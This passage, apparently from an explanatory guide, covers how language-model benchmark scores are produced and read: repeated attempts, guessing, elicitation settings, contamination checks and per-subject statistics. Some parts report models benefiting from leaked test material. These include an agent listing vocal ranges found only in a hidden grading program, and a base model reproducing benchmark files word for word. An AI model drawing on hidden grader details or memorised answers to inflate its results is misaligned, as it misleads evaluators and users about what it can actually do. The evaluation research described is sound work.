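10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The same model can get different scores depending on how many attempts it is allowed and how many must be correct. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per question, its expected score is 70%. With five attempts, it is 84% if at least three must be correct, and 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵) if one is enough.

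Real gains are usually smaller, because questions differ in difficulty. A model that lacks a fact needed for a question will tend to get it wrong every time, so after one wrong answer, the next attempt at that question is more likely to be wrong. For example, a model might always get 60% of the questions right, never get 20% of them, and have an even chance on the remaining 20%. It would also average 70%, but extra attempts would help it much less.

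| Rule | Every question at 70% | Mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of five | 84% | 70% |
| Any of five | 99.8% | 79% |
| All five | 17% | 61% |

Majority voting can lower a score. If a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the majority answer from five attempts is correct only 32% of the time. Voting helps on questions where the correct answer is the model's most common one.

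A user could apply the majority rule by running the model five times, since it needs no answer key. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so it reflects what a user would get only if something can pick out the correct attempt. In programming, automatic tests can sometimes do that, and OpenAI allowed GPT-4 ten attempts at each Codeforces problem. A lawyer with five conflicting answers has no such test, so for exams, pass@5 mostly shows whether the model can produce the correct answer at all.

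### Consistency across repeated trials

Someone who relies on a model every day may care more about the opposite measure, the probability that all *k* attempts are correct. Kelly and colleagues write it as pass^k. They collected six answers to each question. If *c* of *n* answers are correct, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, then

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

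pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, there are 15 ways to choose four of those attempts. All 15 contain at least one correct answer, so the question's pass@4 is 100%, but only five contain all correct answers, so its pass^4 is 33%. Kelly and colleagues score a group of variants by multiplying the pass^4 values of its four questions.

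| Model | One attempt | Any of four | All four | All four, on all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

These results show how badly the independence assumption can fail. If every question were equally difficult for GPT-6.2 Astra and its attempts were independent, its 97.8% score would imply that it answers almost 100% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts and 91.5% correctly all four times. Both actual scores were within half a point of 97.8%, so nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time, and running it again would hardly help. GPT-6 Luna is less predictable, and a second attempt corrects many of its errors. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that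 a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

Google DeepMind released the test on 24 November 2026. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, wrote that the best model still fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions. That figure applies to groups of four questions with sixteen answers in total. For single questions with four attempts, the rate is about one in forty.

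Even one in forty overstates how often the model would fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on their trial panel had got it wrong at least once. People got 90.8% of the 136 original questions right, but each person answered a question only once rather than sixteen times, so there is no human figure comparable to the 92.4%.

### Reading the answer off the text

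An evaluator can get a multiple-choice answer from a model in two ways. The first is to take the most probable letter, as in GPT-3's MMLU test. This always yields an answer, even from a model that would have written something else, but it leaves no room for reasoning. The second is to let the model write and then find the letter in its text. Mai and Liang chose this for HELM, partly because many companies no longer let outsiders see the probabilities. With this method, a model loses marks for an answer in the wrong form, so the score also measures whether it follows instructions.

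A model that reasons at length can also reach the output limit before it answers. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 hit the limit on 2.0% of its attempts, which affected nearly 15% of the groups. Smaller models also sometimes worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. A program that checks only the last line marks such a response wrong. That mark is right for a user who reads only the last line, but it is misleading about whether the model could do the working.

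Another model often marks free-text answers. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers Gemini marked wrong. Claude flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct. At that rate, marking errors hardly affect the ranking, although the two models could make the same mistakes.

### Guessing and scoring rules

Most AI evaluations give one mark for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that rule, a model should always guess. Suppose two models can each answer 60 questions on a 100-question test with four options per question. The one that leaves the rest blank scores 60, while the one that guesses at random scores 70 on average. Some exams for people have corrected for this by deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer, which brings the second model's average back to 60.

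Guessing can lower a model's score on an exam that gives credit for blank answers, as GPT-4's result on the AMC 10 shows. The contest gives 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for a wrong answer. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, below the 37.5 that a blank paper would have received.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports guessing separately from knowledge. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on many subjects and measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of those cases and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 55%. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so a ranking by correct answers alone would hide how often it guesses.

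The guessing rate can mislead as well, because it covers only the questions that a model can't answer. A model that knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest makes about six false statements, while one that knows 40 and guesses on 20% of the rest makes twelve. A reader needs both the share of correct answers and the guessing rate to work out how many false statements to expect.

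Evaluators can also ask the model to state how confident it is in each answer. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, ranks models by accuracy but also reports how far their stated confidence is from their actual results. Answers given with 90% confidence should be right about nine times in ten. If only half of them are right, users can't rely on the stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones, even if the model ranks high on accuracy.

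### The best achievable score or the typical one

The best achievable score shows what a model can do when an evaluator works to bring out its abilities. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because the setup may be at fault. GPT-5.6 Sol looked almost unable to play the ARC games on the standard setup, and OpenAI traced much of the trouble to software that deleted the model's reasoning after each move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Anyone assessing whether a model could do something dangerous should want the best score, because a determined user will also look for better settings. The drawback is that an evaluator can keep raising the score with more prompts, attempts and tools, with no natural place to stop. Part of the rise will be luck unless the final run uses questions that played no part in the tuning, as it did for GPT-4's exams.

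Buyers can use a score measured under typical conditions to judge how a model will perform in ordinary use. Those conditions usually mean one attempt, the product's normal settings and a price the buyer would pay. OpenAI made this argument for its higher ARC-AGI-3 score, since it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. The company gains from the argument, but it is a good one for people who use those products. It is weaker for developers whose own software doesn't keep the model's reasoning.

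Neither score is ideal for deciding which of two models is better. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup by saying that a common interface without any provider's special settings makes the comparison fair. But there was also a dispute over whether that interface was an outdated version of OpenAI's own, which would have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The same difficulty arose in HELM with Claude's dialogue format.

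ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups and says it will label each one. With little extra effort, exam evaluators could also report the score from one attempt at default settings beside their best result. A law firm choosing a research assistant would look mainly at the default score, while a regulator worried about misuse would look mainly at the best result.

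## Testing whether the model has seen the questions

Part of a score may come from contamination, whatever the elicitation settings, because developers train models on much of the public web, which contains past exam papers, answer keys and solutions to old contest problems. Evaluators usually have to estimate how large that part is without access to the training data.

### Kinds of exposure

| What the model had access to | Claims this undermines | What the score can still show |
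|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a question with its answer | All claims that rest on that question | That the model can recall it |
| Exact copy without the answer | Few, though the wording is familiar | Most of what it showed before |
| Paraphrase with a solution | That the model worked out the solution itself | That it recognises a known problem in new words |
| Discussion of the answer, or part of a solution | The same, to a lesser degree | That it can complete a partly known solution |
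| Other questions of the same type | Wider ability, and any lead over models with less practice | That it can answer new questions of this type |
| The web during the test | What the model knows unaided, and its rank among people who sat a closed exam | What the model and a search engine can do together |

Deleting exact copies of the questions from the training data solves only part of the problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions, and text that another model wrote.

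Training on similar questions isn't cheating in itself, since people practise on past papers too. OpenAI included part of the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, in GPT-4's training data, and checked that the separate test questions were not there. GPT-4 then scored 92.0% on the test. OpenAI advised readers to place this result between the score of a model new to the test and that of a model tuned for it. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve school arithmetic problems of this kind, but weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning in general. Comparing it with the score of a model that had no such practice would be unfair.

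Checking the training data cannot reveal whether a model looked up the answer key during the test. To rule that out, the evaluator has to block web access or read the record of the model's searches.

### Text matching

The simplest check is to search the training data for the text of each question, which only someone with the data can do. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from both the exams and the training data. It then searched the training data for three random 50-character pieces of each question, or for the whole question if it was shorter than 50 characters. It flagged a question if any of these matched.

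This method usually still detects a copy with a single small change. Suppose a question has 300 characters, and the copy in the training data differs by one character near the middle. A random 50-character piece includes that character about a fifth of the time, so the chance that all three pieces include it and the method misses the copy is under 1%. But if someone has changed a name or number at least once in every 50 characters, no piece can match.

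Text matching also flags questions that the model never saw. The stock line "Which one of the following, if true, most strengthens the argument?" has 54 letters, which is long enough that an older exam in the training data could trigger a match. The Advanced Placement exam in English literature includes passages from published poems and novels, so a match there may show only that the poem or novel was in the training data. OpenAI ignored the answers when searching, so a match doesn't show whether the training data also included the answer.

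Paraphrases are a much bigger gap in these tests. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates. These are training examples that pose the same task as a test question in other words, pose a more general version of it, or supply the key idea. Software picked out the most similar texts, and a language model judged whether each was a duplicate. About 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked had at least one duplicate.

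GPT-4's 50-character method would have removed only 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the text-matching methods together would have removed 10.9%. The 76% figure is less certain than these because the judge model checked up to 500 texts per problem, so even a low error rate could produce a false duplicate for many problems. However, a second model rechecked the flagged pairs.

Developers can miss exact copies as well. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's training data. The developers had screened the data and reported a ZebraLogic score. They have since corrected the error.

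Rates from different text-matching checks are hard to compare. OpenAI estimated from 1,000 sampled questions that about 0.6% of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions and estimated that contamination added three to five points, depending on the subject area. Their highest rate, 66.7% in philosophy, is probably six questions out of nine, since 513 questions spread evenly over 57 subjects would be nine per subject.

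### GPT-4's contamination tables

OpenAI compared GPT-4's results on flagged and unflagged questions in each exam. If seeing a question helps, the model should do better on the flagged ones. The comparison is hard to interpret, as three of the exams show.

| Exam | Correct on flagged questions | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT, the US law school entry test | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 51 of 61 (83.6%) |
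| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 34 of 45 (75.6%) | 6 of 10 (60.0%) |
| Medical self-assessment | 146 of 200 (73.0%) | 661 of 880 (75.1%) |

On the LSAT, GPT-4 scored 19.5 points lower on the questions it may have seen than on the rest. Seeing questions beforehand is unlikely to have lowered its score, so those questions were probably harder, or the gap arose by chance. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap this large would occur about one time in forty, so it is not surprising to find one among the more than thirty exam sections OpenAI compared.

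Exposure could still have helped on the LSAT. If GPT-4 would have got only half of the 39 flagged questions right without it, then exposure raised its result on them from 50% to 64% and added five or six correct answers to its exam total. The table can't rule this out, because nobody knows how GPT-4 would have done on those questions if it had never seen them.

The English literature result points the other way, but only ten questions were unflagged. Two more correct answers among those ten would have raised GPT-4's score on them to 80% and reversed the comparison. Allowing for chance, its true advantage on the flagged questions could be between about −17 and +48 percentage points.

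OpenAI concluded from the whole table that contamination had little effect, because removing the flagged questions usually changed the score only slightly and raised it about as often as it lowered it. The score did rise in about as many sections as it fell (15 and 17, with one unchanged), but the small size of the changes is weak evidence. If 4% of an exam's questions are flagged, for example, removing them can hardly change the score, however much exposure helped. OpenAI's "degradation" column also understates the gaps between flagged and unflagged questions. According to its caption, it compares these two groups, but the figures compare unflagged questions with the whole exam. For the LSAT it gives 10%, although the gap between the two groups is almost twice that.

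Combining the sections gives a better test. The 26 multiple-choice sections with a usable count contain 520 flagged questions. GPT-4 got 401 of these right, compared with the roughly 406 it would have got if it had done as well on them as on the unflagged questions in the same sections. Allowing for chance, any benefit from having seen the flagged questions is unlikely to have averaged more than about four percentage points, provided they were no harder than the rest.

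OpenAI's conclusion is therefore reasonable, on average, for the copies it found, but it doesn't cover paraphrases. If the training data contained reworded versions of the unflagged questions, GPT-4's scores would have risen on both flagged and unflagged questions, and the gap between them would have stayed small.

OpenAI reported the lower of the two scores, which protects against some inflation. This reduced GPT-4's SAT mathematics score from 710 to 700. But OpenAI gave no clean score for the three most contaminated exams, where the check flagged 79% to 100% of the questions. GPT-4 still got only 2 out of 5 on two of them, the AP English exams. The check flagged no questions on the bar exam.

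### Problems from before and after the training cutoff

Outsiders can't search a company's training data, but they often know a model's training cutoff, the date after which the data contains little or nothing. They can compare the model's results on questions published before and after that date. Codeforces suits this method because it dates every problem and rates its difficulty from the results of human contestants.

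Soon after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He reported that it solved all ten of the easy Codeforces problems he tried from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the date made no difference, all ten successes would fall among the old problems by chance only about once in 185,000 times. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, then tried easy problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4, whose stated training cutoff was September 2021, regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title and no web access, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

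In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found the same break in a much larger collection of nearly 5,000 problems. They gave GPT-4 one attempt at each problem and submitted its programs to the site.

| Problem difficulty | October 2010 to September 2021 | October 2021 to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (rated 800–1100) | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| Medium (1200–1600) | 43.7% | 0% |
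| Hard (1700–2400) | 11.4% | 0% |

More attempts hardly helped on the newer problems. With five attempts at each medium problem, GPT-4 solved 69% of the old ones at least once and 3% of the new ones. DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama also did worse on easy problems published after March 2023.

A difficulty rating depends on who was competing at the time, so a problem rated 1000 in 2023 may be harder than one rated 1000 in 2013. But this would normally lower the success rate gradually, and a sharp fall at the training cutoff is much easier to explain by contamination. A score based on the old problems would have greatly exaggerated GPT-4's ability to solve new ones. OpenAI estimated the rating of 392 from recent contests, so that figure doesn't have this problem.

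### GitHub mentions and odds ratios

In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), Roberts, Thakur and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 did better on problems that were more widely available online. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, including solutions to contest problems. Using 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, they modelled the share of test cases that GPT-4's program passed as a function of the problem's difficulty and the logarithm of its GitHub count.

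The result is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For problems from before the cutoff, the odds ratio for GitHub mentions was 1.045, which means each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions multiplied GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 1.045. Such a rise would increase odds of 0.25 to 0.261, or a 20% chance to 20.7%.

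The effect per unit is small, but the number of mentions can vary a lot. If Roberts and colleagues used natural logarithms, one unit means about 2.7 times as many mentions, and a thousandfold increase is 6.9 units. That increase would multiply the odds by 1.045^6.9 ≈ 1.36, raising a 20% chance to about 25%.

After the cutoff the odds ratio was 1.000 (95% confidence interval 0.986 to 1.014), so GitHub mentions made no measurable difference. Before the cutoff the interval was 1.039 to 1.051. The link's disappearance after the cutoff is the best reason to attribute it to training data. If popular problems were easier for models in some way that the difficulty rating misses, the link should appear on new problems too.

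The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats every test case as a separate trial, but a correct program passes all of a problem's tests and a bad one may fail nearly all of them. GPT-4 also failed most of the newer problems, which made any link harder to detect. The results for GPT-3.5 are less clear, with odds ratios of 1.025 before the training cutoff and 1.014 after it, and overlapping intervals. GPT-4 was no better at naming the titles of problems with more GitHub mentions, so that test did not support the idea that it had memorized them.

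For the final version of the study, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts and colleagues also found no significant change in the mix of difficulty levels and topics after the cutoff. They added Google's Code Bison, whose odds ratio was 1.031 before its assumed cutoff of February 2023. They had too few later problems for a firm result on that model.

This kind of comparison needs questions published over many years, so it doesn't work for MMLU, which came out all at once. It also needs a reliable training cutoff. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after the cutoff, which would make new problems look easier than they are.

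### Rewritten questions

An evaluator can also write new questions modeled on an old test and compare a model's scores on the two sets. The new questions must be as difficult as the old ones, because otherwise a lower score on them may not be due to contamination.

Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers matched the two sets. Writers aimed for the same number of solution steps, other people solved each problem independently, and the researchers dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, test solvers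 finished an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But Phi-2 dropped by 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation had inflated its score but didn't account for most of it.

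GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF, a replacement with new questions. This drop seems to show a much larger effect, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, deliberately chose harder questions from the web before rewriting them. They also measured the effect of each change, so it is possible to work out how much each contributed to the drop.

| Questions | GPT-4o's score | Change |
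|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | |
| MMLU-CF questions before rewriting | 79.8% | −8.2 |
| Questions reworded | 78.6% | −1.2 |
| Options shuffled as well | 77.9% | −0.7 |
| "None of the other choices" replaces an option in about half the questions | 73.4% | −4.5 |

More than half of the drop came from using different, harder questions. The "None of the other choices" option also makes a question harder, because a test-taker can no longer assume that the right answer is listed. Only the rewording and shuffling, which together accounted for 1.9 points, kept the difficulty about the same. Even those 1.9 points are an uncertain measure of memorisation, because a reworded question may be less clear than the original. Citing the full 14.6-point drop as the effect of contamination on MMLU would greatly overstate that effect.

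Recent models can still lose many points on altered versions of familiar tasks. MaxxBench, from October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Qin, Xie and colleagues tested two models on both versions in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These models may be fitted too closely to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. A trial with human programmers, like the human trial for GSM1k, would help show whether they are.

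### Memorised wording and order

Some tests check for memorised text directly instead of inferring it from a drop in the score. The order of questions in a published file usually carries no meaning. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can compare the probability of the published order with those of, say, 99 random orders. If the published order has the highest probability, the chance of that happening without exposure is 1 in 100. The test misses a model that trained on the questions in shuffled order, and many companies don't reveal the probabilities it needs.

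Qin and colleagues used a method that needs only the text a model writes. They tested four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as chatbots. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A model that had memorised the file might go on to write the next questions. They counted a test question as leaked only if it had not appeared in the prompt and the model reproduced it in full, with its options and correct answer.

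After answering an MMLU question on abstract algebra, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next three questions in the file, in order. It reproduced 6.9% of MMLU in this way, 34.6% of the main GPQA set and 80.1% of GSM8K. It also reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, including the original's misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced under 0.1% of MMLU and none of GPQA.

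To see how much this mattered, the researchers marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell from 78.0% to 76.5%. The adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. But it also misses any question that the model memorised but didn't write out, so finding no leaked questions doesn't prove that the training data was clean.

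A model can also produce a full match without having seen the question in training. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word. A model given one sentence of a pair can often guess the other.

An evaluator can test whether a chatbot has seen a multiple-choice question by hiding one of the wrong options and asking the chatbot to fill it in. A knowledgeable model might find the right answer by reasoning, but reasoning is unlikely to produce the exact words of a particular wrong one. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in the missing option much less often on newly written questions than on existing tests. They still sometimes succeeded on the new questions, probably because the other options followed a pattern.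 For example, if three options are 10, 20 and 40, then 30 is a good guess for the fourth.

Partial matches are weak evidence that a model has seen the questions. Reddy M and Karmakar report signs of memorisation for 72.5% of their MMLU questions. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, 76.6% were partial reconstructions and none were word for word. The researchers interpret this as a diffuse form of memory, but a model that is good at guessing plausible options could produce the same result. Running the test on new questions in the same style would show how many partial matches to expect without exposure.

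When a model works as an agent, its written reasoning can show that it has seen the test material before. Qin and colleagues gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a task to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When they prompted it to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden grading program. They found possible cases like this in 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. A competent musician could guess sensible vocal ranges, so the exact numbers are stronger evidence than the mere inclusion of limits.

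### Gains from similar questions

A new question can still resemble the ones that a model trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much training on similar questions helps by splitting a test in half, training models on reworded versions of one half, and testing them on both. On MuSR, a test of long reasoning problems, Olmo 3 rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on the half it had not trained on. It did not improve on a related test of detective stories, but it scored close to chance there, so a small gain would have been hard to detect.

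The researchers also ran a more realistic experiment with less contamination. They added four reworded copies of each question in one half of the test to a training set of 10,000 examples, a rate based on the duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training.

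The benefit varied by test. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, reworded copies barely helped, and one kind lowered the score. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, they raised the score on the unseen half by 7 points. They also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned something useful about programming in general. The researchers recommend also reporting the score on a second test of the same ability, because a gain on only one test suggests that the model has practiced that test's format.

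### New exams

A newly written exam is the best protection against memorised answers. Some evaluators test models on national exams soon after they take place, as with the Spanish exams of January 2026. The questions can't be in the training data if the model finished training before anyone published them. The model can still benefit from practice on older papers, and the new exam may be easier or harder than earlier ones.

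Results from new exams are mixed. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) tests models on the JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Scores on the May 2025 exam were lower than on the 2019–2024 exams by 5.3 points for GPT-5, 4.7 for o3 and 4.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while open models scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher. The 2025 exam provided 190 questions, and with that many, the score of a model that gets about 80% right can vary by nearly six points either way by chance. The three drops are also not independent, because a few unusually hard questions would lower all three scores.

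*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent drop in scores on the 2025 and 2026 editions of Poland's exams for doctors and dentists. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, compares scores on questions based on sources from before and after each model's cutoff. Fourteen of fifteen models did at least as well on the newer material. This is little evidence about the latest models, since only three questions were based on sources from after GPT-5.4's cutoff. The newer material may also be easier, which could hide a small effect of contamination.

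These studies suggest that leading models could lose a few points on a new professional or academic exam paper, but they show no collapse like GPT-4's on new Codeforces problems. The ERNIE results show that we can't assume this for every model, so evaluators should still run the checks on less familiar models.

A new exam also doesn't stay new for long. Zhao and colleagues kept 10,000 MMLU-CF questions private and prepared another 10,000 of similar difficulty for publication. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both halves before publication, so a later model that does clearly better on the public half has probably trained on it. Private questions can leak too, because testing a company's model usually requires sending the questions to its servers. Zhang and colleagues therefore withheld a small number of finished GSM1k problems from all companies, so that they could check later whether the others had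 leaked.

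## Reading a score subject by subject

A model's overall score can hide a weak subject, even if the model has never seen the questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU overall, but it scored 69% in US foreign policy and only 26% in college chemistry, which is about what guessing would give. Hendrycks and colleagues found that nine of its ten worst subjects rely on mathematics or calculation.

Breakdowns by subject can mislead too, because many subjects have few questions. MMLU's test file has 14,042 questions (37 fewer than the original paper reports). Ten subjects have exactly 100 questions each and the median subject has 173, based on the counts in EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a testing program.

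### Chance error in a subject score

A subject's questions are a sample of all the questions its writers could have asked. With a different sample, the same model would score a little higher or lower, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model scores 90% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 6 points, so it runs from 84% to 96%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way should contain the model's true score.

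| Part of MMLU | Questions | Standard error at 90% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest subjects | 100 | 3.0 points | ±5.9 points |
| Median subject | 173 | 2.3 | ±4.5 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 0.8 | ±1.5 |
| Whole test | 14,042 | 0.25 | ±0.5 |

The simple formula works poorly for small tests and for scores near 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate. For 90 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. The difference matters most for a perfect score. On 100 questions, the simple formula then gives an error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

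Both methods assume that the questions are independent. They are not independent in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, because a model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several questions at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. The same problem arises in professional exams that ask several questions about one case. MMLU also contains some repeated questions, but Stanford AIMS's *MMLU* counts 13,937 distinct questions, so the repeats hardly affect the overall error.

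Asking each question several times reduces the luck that comes from the model's varying answers, but not the luck that comes from which questions the test includes. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. Asking each question four times instead of once reduces the standard error by about 29%, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than about 42%.

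### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 questions right and model B gets 84. If they had answered different questions, the standard error of the six-point difference would be 4.7 points. The 95% interval would run from about −3 to +15 points, so the difference would be weak evidence that A is better.

When both models answer the same questions, an evaluator can make a paired comparison, which is usually more precise. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong matter, because the rest don't favour either model. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour A as B.

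A six-point lead can therefore be strong or weak evidence. If A alone was right on six questions and B alone on none, a split that uneven would occur by chance only 3% of the time. If A alone was right on 12 and B alone on six, the figure is 24%. The totals are 90 and 84 in both cases, so a reader who sees only the two scores can't tell which case applies.

Miller gives a general formula for the standard error of the difference, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' marks across the questions:

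SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* · SE(A) · SE(B)).

Models tend to miss the same questions, so *r* is usually positive and the paired error is smaller than the unpaired one. Calculating the paired error requires each model's result on every question, or at least *r*, and most announcements include neither.

Even with pairing, a subject score can detect only large differences. Miller estimates that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, assuming that a model's answers don't vary between runs. Professional law is the only MMLU subject with that many. If answers do vary and each model answers each question once, the smallest reliably detectable difference on 100 questions is about 19 points by Miller's method. That figure is for models scoring around 50% and would be smaller for models near 90%.

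### Testing 57 subjects at once

An evaluator who tests at the 5% level accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models. Comparing two such models in all 57 subjects would produce 57 × 0.05 = 2.85 false differences on average. If the subjects are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is about 95%. A claim that one model is better at sociology and the other at nutrition could easily be due to chance.

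Picking out a model's best and worst subjects causes the same trouble, because scores vary by chance. If a model's true score were 90% in each of 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject, its worst subject would typically come out at about 83% and its best at about 96%. A reader would probably try to explain a weakness that doesn't exist. GPT-3's 43-point gap between foreign policy and chemistry is far too large for chance to explain.

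The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.09% for each subject. The six-to-none split would no longer count as a difference, and A would have to win at least 12 disagreements if it lost none. This correction prevents most false findings but also misses many real differences. An evaluator interested in law would do better to name that subject before seeing any results and test it alone. Surprising results in other subjects are worth following up with new questions.

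*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) applies this caution to rankings of 15 models on MMLU. It averages each model's results over 100 versions of the prompt, then calculates the range of ranks that the data support. In one subject, the data could not separate any of the models, so their published order was uninformative. In high-school macroeconomics, the data separated several groups of models, but many models within those groups remained indistinguishable.

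### Micro-average and macro-average

Evaluators can combine subject scores in two ways. The micro-average is the share of all questions the model answered correctly, so subjects with more questions count for more. The macro-average is the plain average of the 57 subject scores, so every subject counts equally.

Professional law makes up 10.9% of MMLU's questions and therefore of the micro-average, but only 1.8% of the macro-average, which weights all 57 subjects equally. The ten smallest subjects together have fewer questions than law, but they make up 17.5% of the macro-average. One question in college chemistry affects the macro-average as much as 15 questions in law.

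The two averages can rank models differently, for example when model A beats model B by ten points in law and B beats A by half a point in each of the other 56 subjects.

| Average | A's gain from law | B's gain from other subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 10 × 0.109 = 1.09 | 0.5 × 0.891 = 0.45 | A leads by 0.65 |
| Macro | 10 × 1/57 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 56/57 = 0.49 | B leads by 0.32 |

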